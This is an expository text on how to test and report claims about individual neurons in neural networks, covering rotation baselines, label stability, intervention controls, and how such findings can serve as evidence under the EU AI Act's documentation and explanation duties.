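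Dividing each neuron's activations by their standard deviation before rotating removes this dependence on scale, but correlations between neurons remain and can still let one shared signal dominate most mixtures. I'd want to see the result with and without rescaling, and with extreme tokens left out if the layer has any.

An untrained copy of the network is a useful second comparison, because ReLU clipping makes the original axes different from rotated ones even without training. If the best neuron in the untrained copy beats its rotations by a similar margin, training explains little of the advantage.

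Passing the test shows that the concept lines up better with the network's own axes than with random ones, but the alignment can still be weak. De Varda and colleagues found a consistent advantage for the original axes of language models, of only a few hundredths in correlation. Passing also doesn't show that the network uses the neuron, since a neuron with outgoing weights of zero can pass. If neuron 137 fails, it still detects cats with 91% accuracy, but the researcher no longer has grounds to think its axis is special.

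### Checking the label on other data

Neuron labels come from a finite set of test inputs, and a different set might produce a different label. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, work out how large this problem can be. They treat labelling as machine learning in reverse. Training searches for a network that matches a human concept, while labelling searches a list of concepts for the one that best matches a neuron. Standard results on how well a trained model generalises therefore also apply to labelling.

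For a list C of concepts and n independently drawn test images, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every concept's measured accuracy is within

r = √(log(2|C|/δ) / (2n))

of its true accuracy, where log is the natural logarithm. The concept with the highest measured score is therefore at most 2r worse than the truly best one. With 1,198 concepts, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, r is 0.023, so the chosen label gives up at most 4.6 percentage points of accuracy.

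The bound is much looser for intersection over union, the score that Network Dissection uses, where n is the number of images in which the neuron fires, the concept appears, or both. If that is 100 of the 10,000 images, r rises to 0.23, far above Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04. Network Dissection counts pixels, which are far more numerous, but neighbouring pixels in one photograph are not independent evidence. The bound is for the worst case, and typical errors are smaller.

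Yan and colleagues also simulated a rare concept, present in one image in 1,000. As the sample grew, accuracy stabilized fastest, while the area under the ROC curve (AUROC, the chance that the neuron ranks a random image with the concept above one without it) was among the slowest to stabilize. Stabilizing quickly is a poor reason to choose accuracy, because a neuron that never fired would have been right on 99.9% of images, compared with 95.1% for the simulated neuron. Only 1.8% of the images on which the simulated neuron fired contained the concept.

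Yan and colleagues measure stability directly by resampling the test set. They draw 100 new sets of the same size from the original images, with repeats allowed, and relabel the neuron on each. They then report a set of labels instead of one, adding the most frequent labels first until the set covers 95 of the 100 runs. They applied this to Network Dissection and to CLIP-Dissect, which replaces hand-labelled pixels with a model trained to match images with text. The table gives the share of runs that agreed on the most common label and the average number of labels needed to cover 90% of runs.

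| Network | Network Dissection: agreement | Labels needed | CLIP-Dissect: agreement | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 2.1 | 66.9% | 3.1 |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 91.3% | 1.3 | 51.2% | 5.9 |
| ConvNeXt-base | 27.8% | 7.0 | 53.7% | 5.6 |

Neither method is consistently more stable, and a label that Network Dissection gives to a ConvNeXt neuron is close to a guess among seven labels. Labels can also change with the size of the test set. Across sets of 100 to 50,000 images, CLIP-Dissect gave one ResNet-50 neuron the related labels "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage", but it labelled another "python", "reptiles" and "sculpture".

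Yan and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability that the set of labels includes the right one. The proof assumes that the right concept is on the list and that its true score exceeds every other concept's by some fixed margin. A neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts may have no single right concept, and near-synonyms leave almost no margin. The proof also treats the 100 runs as independent trials, although they all use the same images.

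That reuse limits what resampling can detect. Yan and colleagues give the example of a chest X-ray model with a neuron labelled "lung opacity" that actually responds to markings added by a particular hospital. If the markings and the opacity always appear together in the test set, they also do so in every resampled copy, and the wrong label looks stable. Only images from another source, such as a hospital with different markings, can show which of the two the neuron responds to.

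### Intervening on the neuron

Once several neurons have passed the selectivity checks, more selectivity data may not distinguish them. Bocini's master's thesis, *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence* (2025), examined ten highly selective neurons in CLIP, an image-and-text model. Their selectivity scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were all near 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.0002. Bocini also gave each neuron a causal score, a score for robustness to noise and other image changes, and a score for whether people recognised the concept in its images. The average of the selectivity, causal and robustness scores predicted human recognition better than selectivity alone did, but ten neurons are too few for a firm conclusion.

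The causal score measured how far the model's final description of an image moved when Bocini silenced a neuron or doubled its activation. He first multiplied each neuron's activation by 1 and checked that nothing changed, to avoid mistaking a software fault for a causal effect. A large movement shows that the neuron matters for something, but not that it matters because of its concept.

To interpret an effect, we need to know what happens when we do the same thing to other neurons. Good controls come from the same layer and have similar activation sizes and outgoing weights, since a neuron with large activations and weights will usually have a large effect whatever it responds to. The formula from the rotation test works here too, so if 3 of 199 matched control neurons have at least as large an effect, p is again 0.02.

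The replacement value matters as much as the controls. Setting a neuron to zero is simple, but the neuron may almost never take that value, and the network may then fail because it lacks an input that is normally present. Yavuz found a clear case in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. The model answered ten two-option questions about capital cities. Yavuz picked 12 neurons with large effects and measured the margin, the gap between the model's raw scores for the right and wrong options.

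| Change to the 12 neurons | Fall in the margin |
|---|---|
| set to zero | 27% |
| 12 random neurons set to zero instead | about 0% |
| replaced with their values from other capital questions | about 0% |

The group of 12 neurons passed the comparison with random neurons. It also reduced the margin by 24% on ten new questions, and its effects carried over to rephrasings. Yet the neurons had almost the same activations for every question. A typical activation was 2.53 in size and differed from its average by only 0.12. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed to answer at all, and nothing suggests that they carried information about Paris or Stockholm. A researcher who ran only the random controls could have reported 12 "capital city neurons".

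Replacing a neuron's value with its value on another input is a better test of what the neuron represents than setting it to zero. The other input should differ in the concept and match in everything else. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports an encouraging example in Llama 3.1 8B, using questions that require going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. It identifies small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as city to state, and shows that steering them changes the model's answer.

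An intervention can also understate a neuron's effect, because later components sometimes compensate for a disabled one. Yavuz cites work by Wang and colleagues on "backup" attention heads, which become active after the main ones are disabled, and by McGrath and colleagues on the "Hydra effect", in which later layers make up for a missing one. Suppose neuron 137 normally adds 3 to the score for "cat", and a later neuron adds 2 whenever that score is low. Silencing neuron 137 then lowers the score by only 1.

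A small effect from removing a neuron doesn't show that the network ignores it in normal operation, because later layers may compensate. An investigator can measure the neuron's direct contribution before later layers respond, hold the later components at their normal values, or silence the suspected backups at the same time. An investigator can also reverse the test by replacing everything outside a group of neurons, as in the subject-verb circuit experiments. If the behaviour survives both removing the group and removing everything else, the network has more than one way to produce it.

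### The diagnosis of "hallucination neurons"

Even a well-controlled effect does not show that the named neurons are the only ones that could have produced it. In 2025, Gao and colleagues reported "H-neurons", a tiny set of neurons in language models that they associated with hallucination, the production of false statements. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) ran five checks on this claim, using Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a related medical model.

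Researchers looking for H-neurons asked each model every question ten times and kept only the questions it got right every time or never. They then trained a probe to distinguish correct from incorrect answers using the contributions of all 348,160 MLP neurons. The probe had an L1 penalty, which drives most weights to zero, and any neuron left with a non-zero weight counted as an H-neuron.

Detection worked better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5) with between 4 and 9 neurons in Gemma. The probe's AUROC was 0.81 on trivia, 0.97 on biomedical and 0.63 on general web questions. MedGemma's figures were slightly lower. A probe trained on trivia still reached 0.87 on the biomedical questions.

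The identity of the neurons was much less certain. When two neurons carry the same signal, weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all have an L1 penalty of 1, so small chance differences in the data determine which neuron is listed. An L2 penalty sums the squares of the weights, giving 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5) and 1 for the other two, so both neurons stay in. If the two penalties favour different neurons, that suggests the neurons are interchangeable. The table shows the five checks, with results for Gemma unless labelled MedGemma.

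| Check | Warning sign | Result |
|---|---|---|
| correlation with neurons that the probe left out | more than about 30% have a partner above 0.7 | 19 of 22 do |
| overlap of the selected sets when the training data are resampled | below 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.69 |
| share of the selected neurons that also rank top under an L2 penalty | below 50% | 0% to 25% |
| effect of suppression, compared with random neurons from the same layers | no effect beyond the random neurons' | accuracy on trivia falls from 49.6% to 47.2%; with random neurons, it is 48.2% |
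| overlap between data sets and between models | at or near zero | 4, 1 and 0 shared neurons between pairs of data sets, none in all three; 3 shared with MedGemma |

Cavus and colleagues conclude that their results refine the original claim rather than refute it. They accept that the neurons detect hallucinations and have a causal effect, but reject the idea that hallucination happens in these particular neurons. The evidence for detection and against uniqueness is convincing, but their causal evidence is weaker than they suggest.

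Cavus and colleagues' significance test compares suppressing the H-neurons with no intervention, not with suppressing random neurons. On trivia, suppressing the H-neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, and suppressing random neurons lowered it by 1.4. On biomedical questions in MedGemma, suppressing the H-neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while suppressing random neurons *raised* it by 1.8. Accuracy also fell whether the team suppressed the H-neurons or doubled their activations, although suppressing neurons that cause false answers should raise accuracy if it has any effect. General damage to the model could explain this, and the team says it cannot rule that out.

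Two of the other checks also need a baseline. Among 348,160 neurons, an ordinary neuron may often have a highly correlated partner, and the study doesn't report how often. Trivia and biomedical questions share four neurons, far more than two random selections would (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁷), but a probe that merely favours highly active neurons would also pick the same ones repeatedly. The team describes its thresholds as empirical guidelines, so a study shouldn't fail just because it narrowly misses one.

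### Testing every subset of a group

Yavuz tested uniqueness more exhaustively, starting from a demonstration by Goodfire. In that demonstration, Qwen3-32B answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King* and switched to "Simba" when researchers removed 18 neurons. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers made little difference. To find out how many neurons in such a group are needed, Yavuz studied groups of 12, which have 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test every one.

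The experiment tested Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B on two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model must first identify Simba and then Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). In this example, the answer counted as flipped when the model's score for Simba overtook its score for Scar.

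| Result | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| questions flipped by the 12 chosen neurons | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| questions flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| size of the smallest subset that flips an answer | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| flipped questions where two subsets with no neuron in common each suffice | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

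Few of the groups needed all their members to change the answer. Many could be split into two parts, each of which changed the answer on its own. Yavuz concludes that a successful group intervention proves that some sufficient intervention exists, but does not show which neurons the model needs.

Separate subsets were more common when the model was less sure of its answer. They existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with a margin below 4, but only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data and calls the pattern exploratory. Arithmetic alone would produce a similar pattern. Suppose each of 12 neurons shifts the margin by 1. Overturning a margin of 4.5 takes five neurons, which leaves seven others that could also do it. Overturning a margin of 6.5 takes seven, and the remaining five are not enough. The group looks replaceable in the first case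 and unique in the second, although the neurons work in the same way in both. Anyone who claims that a group is unique should therefore report the margin.

These groups were more specific to their questions than the "capital city" group was. Their effects carried over to rephrasings of the same question, but on other questions they moved the answer only 9% to 18% of the way to a flip in the median case. Still, replacing the neurons' activations with those from an unrelated two-step question removed 85% to 92% of the margin, so much of the effect came from disrupting "Scar" and did not depend on supplying "Simba".

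The models are small, and Yavuz changed activations only at the last token of the prompt. The 12 candidates also came from a ranking that favours neurons with strong individual effects, so the search could not find alternatives outside the group or neurons that matter only in combination. The counts of separate subsets therefore probably understate how many alternatives the whole model contains. Yavuz did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons, so the results don't contradict that demonstration.

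### Necessary and readable, but without the supposed meaning

A component can matter to a task, and its activation can reveal which task the model is doing, even if the activation doesn't carry the instruction to do that task. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows this for attention heads. The same reasoning applies to neurons, though they are smaller than heads.

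Quirke studied three language models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. In Qwen2.5-7B, disabling five attention heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer to clock-time questions by 1.875, which made the answer about 6.5 times less likely. The largest fall on any other kind of question was 0.486. A simple classifier could identify the kind of question from the selected heads. After Quirke disabled the leading head, restoring its normal activations over the prompt reversed 82% of the damage.

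Many studies would stop there and call it a "time arithmetic head", but Quirke went on to move the head's activation from a question about adding times into one about subtracting them. If the activation represents "add", the model should lean more towards the answer that addition gives. It did, by 1.209 in log-probability. But an activation from another subtraction question produced a slightly larger shift, 1.338. The head was carrying something broad about the prompt, and the apparent transfer of addition was a side effect.

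Quirke ran the full transfer test on roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and no head passed all the tests. To check whether the method could succeed, he added a direction known to represent a task to prompts that left the task open, which raised the success rate from 27% to 80%. The same direction had no effect when the prompt explicitly specified a different task, which is the harder condition used to test the heads. In a tiny model trained on addition and subtraction, a similar intervention worked only in the one training run out of three that had formed a strong, compact signal for the operation. The negative results therefore show that the first three kinds of evidence do not guarantee transfer, but some component in these models could still carry an instruction such as "add".

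### Matching the tests to the claim

A researcher doesn't need every test for every claim. Someone who wants a cat detector doesn't have to show that the network uses it, and someone who wants to change the network's behaviour may not care whether other neurons would work too. Researchers should choose the significance level, controls and data before the final test, because two analysts who choose them afterwards can reach different conclusions about the same network.

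| Claim | Tests it needs | When to call it robust |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron responds selectively to the concept | scores over its whole range of activity on new data; relabelling on resampled data; a second data source | the label stays the same in most resamples and on the second source, and the neuron clearly beats trivial answers such as "never" |
| The concept lines up with this neuron's axis | random-rotation null with the same selection on both sides; rescaled neurons; an untrained copy | p is below the chosen level after correction for every concept tried, with and without rescaling, and the untrained copy shows a smaller advantage |
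| The network uses the neuron | silencing it and replacing it with typical values; many matched control neurons; a check for compensation | the effect exceeds nearly all the controls' effects and doesn't depend on setting the neuron to zero |
| The neuron carries the concept to the output | activations swapped between inputs that differ in the concept; controls with the same concept or the same answer | the output changes to what the concept predicts, by clearly more than in the controls |
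| These neurons, and no others, do the job | correlations with other neurons; repeated selection on resampled data; a search for separate groups, inside and outside the named one | selection keeps returning the same neurons, and no separate group has the same effect at the reported margin |
| Models of this kind develop such a neuron | the relevant tests above, repeated on independently trained models | a matching neuron passes them in most of the training runs |

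## What a neuron finding can prove in an audit or compliance file

A company may want to cite a neuron finding as evidence that its system is fair or safe. It then has to convince people who weren't involved in the research and may never see the model's weights. How much the finding has to prove depends on the rules for the file. The European Union's AI Act specifies in detail what such a file must contain.

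### What the EU AI Act asks for

The relevant duties fall mainly on providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applications. A provider develops a system or puts it on the market, while a deployer, such as an employer, uses it. The provider must write technical documentation showing that the system complies with the Act. The provisions that apply most directly to evidence from inside a model are *Annex IV*, *Article 13*, *Article 14* and *Article 86*, all available in the European Commission's online edition of the law.

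| Provision | Who owes it | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Annex IV, point 2(b) | provider, in the technical documentation | the system's "general logic", its main design choices, what it optimises for and "the relevance of the different parameters" |
| Annex IV, point 2(e) | provider, in the technical documentation | an assessment of human oversight, including technical measures that help deployers interpret the outputs |
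| Article 13 | provider, to the deployer | a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, with instructions |
| Article 14 | provider, to the people who oversee the system | the means to interpret the output correctly, taking into account, for example, the available interpretation tools |
| Article 86 | deployer, to a person affected by a decision | "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision |

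None of these provisions mentions neurons, activations or circuits. The closest term is "parameters" in point 2(b), which appears in a list of design choices and so more plausibly means the factors the designers wanted the system to consider than the model's weights, which engineers also call parameters. A neuron finding could help describe a system's general logic, but the Act doesn't require one.

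*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of these duties. Articles 13 and 14 and the documentation rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter and keeps its original date of 2 August 2026, which Austria's Sozialministerium (2025) gave in a consumer manual. However, Article 86 covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear how much anyone can use the right before then.

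An outside expert may never check a neuron claim in such a file. According to the European Union's amending regulation, biometric systems are the only Annex III use that currently involves outside assessors, called notified bodies. Providers of other Annex III systems, such as recruitment software, assess their own. Under Annex VII, according to the European Commission, even a notified body gets the trained model and its parameters only after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, though it can demand more evidence or run its own tests. Without the parameters or the recorded activations, it can't verify a claim about a neuron.

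In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) translate the Act's duties into checks an assessor could carry out. They derive seven checks from Article 14, such as whether an operator can take manual control and whether the system keeps tamper-evident logs. All seven concern procedures and product features, and none covers a model's internals. But the paper also lists explainability among the model properties an assessor may verify, so an assessment could use internal evidence.

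European standards bodies were still writing the technical standards for the Act when Buscemi and colleagues published in December 2025. In July 2026, the European Union cited the delay as one reason for the new dates. Without finished standards, a provider has to decide for itself what counts as good evidence from inside a model.

### Whether two analysts would file the same statement

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested whether two competent analysts studying the same model with the same software would put the same statement in the file. The study covered circuits, not single neurons. A circuit here is a set of connections between a model's attention heads and MLP layers that accounts for one behaviour. The study used GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 such connections.

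The behaviour was completing sentences such as "When Ana and Ben went to the shop, Ben gave a bag to", where the model should continue with "Ana". To find the circuit, an analyst has to make seven choices:

- the search method;
- what to put in place of a connection's normal signal when removing it;
- which altered prompts supply the replacement signals;
- the metric that scores a circuit;
- the threshold that determines the circuit's size;
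- the wording of the test prompts;
- the random seed, which selects the sample of prompts.

Mahale tested combinations of options, all taken from published work. One of the seven search methods crashed every time, which left 15,840 settings. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of them, so the other 7,561 each yielded a claim.

A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement for the technical file. It recorded whether the behaviour depended mainly on early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit was sparse, moderate or distributed, based on how many heads and MLP layers it involved. The program produced nine different statements. The most common was "early layers, distributed" (41.1% of the settings), followed by "late layers, sparse" (28.5%). A regulator who received both would have two contradictory descriptions of the same model.

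The flip rate F is the probability that two settings picked at random lead to different statements. If n_c settings lead to statement c, and there are N settings in all, then

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

Suppose six of ten settings give "early", three give "late" and one gives "middle". Then F = 1 − (30 + 6 + 0)/90 = 0.6, so 60% of pairs of settings disagree. In Mahale's study, 73.2% did. The table shows how much disagreement remained after various attempts to reduce it.

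| Comparison | Pairs of settings with different statements |
|---|---|
| all settings that yielded a claim | 73.2% |
| same random seed | 73.1% |
| same replacement method | 70.1% |
| same scoring metric | 59.4% |
| statement names only the layers | 57.3% |
| simplest statement for an affected person, with two possible versions | 39.5% |
| statement names only the layers, and circuits have the same size | 27.1% |

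Standardising the metric helps more than standardising any other choice, but most pairs still disagree. The differences in wording also reflect real differences between the circuits, as the median pair shared only 4% of their combined connections.

From these results, Mahale proposes a rule for deciding when a claim is fit for a compliance file. Let π* be the share of settings that lead to the commonest statement. The claim is *filable* at tolerance α if

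π* ≥ 1 − α.

For a claim to pass at a tolerance of 20%, at least 80% of the settings must agree. Only 41.1% did, so the claim failed at 20% and at the stricter tolerances of 10% and 5%. The simplest statement for an affected person reached 72.9%, which is also below 80%.

The rule is less strict than it sounds. If 80% of settings lead to one statement and each of the others leads to a different one, two randomly chosen settings disagree about 36% of the time (1 − 0.8²). A vague claim also passes easily. Every setting would support "the behaviour involves some of the model's layers", but a regulator would learn nothing from it.

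The result also depends on which settings go on the list. Mahale requires the filer to publish the list and justify each entry with a citation, but a company could still include many close variants of a setting that favours its claim. And if all the settings share a mistake, they'll all support the same false statement.

### How far the study reaches

Some of the disagreement comes from inaccurate circuits. A third of the surviving settings gave circuits of only 10 connections, and the smallest circuits completed the sentences correctly about half the time. Accuracy rose to 95% as circuits grew. All the circuits with 5,000 connections led to a single statement, as did all those with 10,000. Requiring a minimum accuracy might therefore remove much of the disagreement, but it would favor larger circuits, and one with 10,000 connections contains nearly a third of the network.

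The metrics also measure different things. For example, sufficiency measures what the circuit can do alone, while comprehensiveness measures what the model loses without it. Two analysts who use different metrics may therefore both be right about what they measured. Comprehensiveness was also overrepresented among the surviving settings, at 52% instead of the planned 25%, because the threshold rejected few circuits under that metric.

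The circuits still carried some information about the model. Among circuits of the same size, statements differed in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for randomly chosen connections. Mahale says the study doesn't show that interpretability is worthless.

This is one author's study of one task in one small model. A planned repeat on Pythia-160m had not been run when the study appeared. The study varied the analysis settings but never rotated the model's axes, so it can't show how often a claim about a single neuron would change under rotation, although the rule can apply to neurons.

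Yan and colleagues' resampling test, for example, already measures π* while varying only the test images. On average, Network Dissection's labels would pass at a tolerance of 10% in their vision transformer but fail at any reasonable tolerance in their ConvNeXt. Also varying the scoring rule and the list of concepts could lower the average π* in both models.

If the claim is about a residual coordinate, the list could also include rotations, since every rotated copy is an equally good version of the model. A statement such as "coordinate 812 tracks the applicant's sex" would hold in almost none of these copies. Claims about MLP neurons don't have this problem.

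### Why evidence may fail to certify an explanation

Even if all the settings agreed, the evidence might still fit more than one explanation. The argument has three premises:

1. The file contains a certain body of evidence, such as the model's outputs on a set of test inputs.
2. Two accounts of how the model works disagree with each other, but both fit all of this evidence equally well.
3. Any procedure that uses only this evidence gives the same verdict whichever account is true.

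The evidence therefore cannot show that either account is true. If the procedure supports the first account, it would have done so even if the second were true.

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, give a mathematical version. Let o stand for everything an assessor can observe and z for a hidden mechanism or quality. The observations have a distribution p(o). An account of the hidden part is a rule q(z | o), which gives the probability of each z for every observation. Together they form

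p_q(o, z) = p(o) q(z | o).

Summing this over all values of z gives p(o) for any q. The assessor therefore can't use the observations to choose one q over another, even if they know p(o) perfectly.

In epidemiology, a count of 100 recorded infections is consistent with 1,000 infections with 10% detected or 200 with 50% detected. Counting for longer doesn't show which is true, but testing a random sample of the population could. Similarly, an assessor choosing between two accounts that fit the same evidence needs a different kind of evidence, or a justified assumption that rules one out.

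A two-layer linear network and a copy with a rotated hidden basis produce exactly the same outputs. Someone who sees only those outputs can't certify any claim about a particular hidden unit, such as unit 137.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which needs support for each particular claim. Mahale's study supports it less than it seems to, because a circuit that is right half the time doesn't fit the behaviour as well as one that is right 95% of the time. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes this problem of poor fit from true non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well. It also distinguishes both from chance variation between data sets or random seeds, and from measuring something other than what the claim is about. The 73.2% probably reflects a mixture of these problems.

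Yavuz's experiments fit the argument better, because separate groups of neurons could each change the same answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination. The file can correctly state that one group changes the answer, but if it calls that group *the* mechanism, another analyst could make the same claim for a different group with equally good evidence.

### Two replies to the argument

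An audit usually concerns one fixed set of weights, so every neuron has a well-defined index. An auditor who has those weights can record neuron 137's activation on any input and silence the neuron to see what happens. Its average activation on a given set of job applications has only one correct value, and a rotated or retrained copy of the model is a different file. Specifying the weights therefore answers the change-of-basis objection for measurements, and it removes the ambiguity that comes from seeing only the outputs.

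Having a model's exact weights doesn't fully justify saying that a neuron "encodes" an applicant's sex. Suppose neuron 137 has high activations for applications from women, and the women in the test set have had more career breaks than the men. The neuron could be responding to sex or to career breaks. To find out which, the auditor needs to run the model on applications from men with career breaks and from women without them, which the exact weights make possible.

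A second reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes this view, treating explanations as models that help people predict and control a system. If removing a direction changes certain decisions, an auditor can rely on that effect even if removing another direction would change them too. Mukundan and colleagues make the related point that the evidence may allow only one forecast but several explanations for it.

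One group of neurons with a measured effect can be enough to show that a problem exists, but showing that the problem is gone takes more evidence. If a company silences a neuron that responds to sex and declares the system fair, it assumes that the model has no other route from sex to the decision. Overdetermination undermines that assumption, because several routes may each be enough to produce the same decision.

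When several explanations remain, Mukundan and colleagues suggest asking whether the proposed action would be justified under all of them. An employer may not know whether its model rejects women because of their sex or because of their career breaks. If neither reason is acceptable, the employer can stop using the score without finding out which is correct. If it wants to keep using the score because career breaks are a legitimate criterion for the job, it has to find out first.

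### One finding in three wordings

The following example is invented. A company sells a language model that reads job applications and recommends whether to invite each applicant. It tests the model on 2,000 applications, half from women and half from men, that it did not use in training or in choosing what to test. It then considers three sentences for its file:

- **Wording A:** "Neuron 137 in layer 12 encodes the applicant's sex."
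- **Wording B:** "A direction in the residual stream after layer 12 predicts the applicant's sex with 88% accuracy, against 50% for guessing."
- **Wording C:** "Removing that direction changes 62 of the 2,000 recommendations. Removing each of 199 random directions with similar variance changes 12 on average and 25 at most."

An engineer might later rotate the model's residual stream without changing the model's function, quantize the model to 4 bits, or fine-tune it for new applications.

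| Wording | After the rotation | After compression | After the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the neuron encodes sex | unaffected, because an MLP neuron keeps its activations | the neuron usually keeps its number, but its accuracy needs a new measurement | a reasonable first guess that needs testing |
| B, the direction predicts sex | still 88%, if the direction rotates too | needs the rotated direction, if the method used a rotation, and a new measurement | needs a new test and perhaps a new direction |
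| C, removing the direction changes decisions | the same 62 decisions change, if the direction rotates too | needs a new measurement on the compressed model | needs a repeat of the whole experiment, controls included |

Wording A looks robust to rotation because the company chose an MLP neuron. If the company had written "residual coordinate 137", the sentence would probably be false in the rotated file. If the update is a new model trained from new random weights, the number 137 no longer means anything, and the company has to look for a new direction before it can make claims B or C.

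Compression also rounds the weights, which can change recommendations by itself. If the 4-bit model's recommendations differ from the original's on 40 applications before anyone removes a direction, the company can't assume that removing it will still change 62 recommendations.

A claim that survives a change is still no use if it is too vague. Wording A gives no data set, score or comparison, so a reader can't tell what result would refute it. If neuron 137 identifies an applicant's sex correctly in 74% of cases, "encodes" leaves out the 26% of errors. The word also suggests that the neuron affects the recommendation, which the company may never have tested.

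Someone else can check wording B, but it concerns only what information is available in the layer. A model that reads applications will often hold information about an applicant's sex, because names, pronouns and hobbies carry it. The model might not use that information when it makes a recommendation.

Only wording C connects the direction to decisions. The direction changed 62 recommendations, more than any of the 199 random directions did, which gives p = 1/200 = 0.005. This doesn't prove discrimination, so the file should also record which way the recommendations changed. It would be more worrying if 51 of the 62 went from rejecting a woman to inviting her than if the changes were evenly split. Since the direction may encode career breaks as well as sex, the company should repeat the test on applications from women without career breaks and men with them.

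A result near zero would not prove fairness either, because other directions may carry the same information. To test for fairness, the company could change the names and pronouns in each application and count how many recommendations change. This test needs no access to the model's internals, and its result stays the same under any function-preserving rotation. It also addresses Annex IV more directly, since point 2(g) requires the metrics the provider used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts". The internal evidence is more useful for finding where the information is and how one might remove it.

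A rejected applicant who asks for an explanation under Article 86 needs a different kind of answer. "Neuron 137 was active" is hardly clear or meaningful. Wording C is easier to understand, but it describes 2,000 other people, and Mukundan and colleagues warn against judging one person from a pattern in a population. The employer could ask the provider to run the removal test on her own application, which would show whether the direction affected her result. The employer would still have to explain what information the direction carries and what else counted in the decision.

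### What to record with the finding

Another analyst should be able to repeat the finding from the file. The table lists what the company in the example would have to record, and what could go wrong without each item.

| Item | Entry in the example | Risk if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| exact weights | a cryptographic hash of the deployed file (a short code that identifies its contents) and its numerical precision | the company tests the original model while employers use a compressed copy |
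| layer and read-out point | the residual stream after layer 12, at the last token, before normalisation | another analyst reads rescaled values or a different stage of the calculation |
| basis | the direction's coordinates in that file, and the matrix of any later rotation | the same coordinates point in an unrelated direction in a rotated copy |
| data | the 2,000 applications, their source and dates, and how the company determined each applicant's sex | the direction tracks first names or career breaks, or the result doesn't apply to new applicants |
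| selection rule | every layer, neuron, direction and setting that the company tried, and how it chose among them | the best of thousands looks like the only one tested |
| controls | the 199 random directions, how the company matched them, and the same analysis on an untrained copy | general damage to the model looks like an effect of sex |
| re-test trigger | any change to the weights, the prompt or the kind of applicant | an old result stays in the file after it has stopped being true |

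Some findings need an extra entry. A finding about a gated neuron needs the sign convention, one about a direction in a layer that permits stretching needs separate reading and removal vectors, and one about a sparse-autoencoder feature needs the trained dictionary.

Much of this already fits under Annex IV. Point 1(a) requires the version of the system and its relation to earlier versions, and point 2(g) requires test logs and dated, signed test reports. Point 2(f) covers changes that the provider has planned in advance, so a company that expects to release a 4-bit version can describe there how it will repeat the test. Point 6 covers relevant changes over the system's lifetime.

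The selection rule is probably the easiest item to leave out, since a company has little reason to list the analyses that didn't work. Mahale's protocol would help because it requires the filer to declare the defensible settings and report how many support the claim and how many gave no result. In Mahale's own study, more than half of the settings gave no result.

The untrained copy shows how accurate a probe can be without anything the model learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper shows a similar problem in BERT, a language model, after giving it random weights. A simple classifier could still predict from its activations, with better than trivial accuracy, whether a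 film review was positive. If a probe on an untrained copy of the recruitment model predicts applicants' sex with 80% accuracy, most of the 88% in wording B comes from the words in the applications rather than from anything the model learned.

The file should also state what happens if a later test fails. Mukundan and colleagues propose a "Validity Case", a document that records each claim's evidence, assumptions and permitted uses, and the remedy if the evidence no longer supports the claim. In the example, the company could commit to withdrawing wording C and reviewing recent recommendations if the effect of removing the direction changes substantially. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety, and an outdated finding in an official file could easily create such confidence.

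A neuron finding may need retesting before the law requires a new assessment. Under the European Union's amending regulation, most high-risk systems already on the market when the new rules start to apply become subject to them only after a significant change in design. A company might reasonably decide that compressing its model to 4 bits isn't a significant change. But compression can move the direction to new coordinates and change the number of affected decisions, so the company should repeat the test whenever the hash of the deployed file changes.
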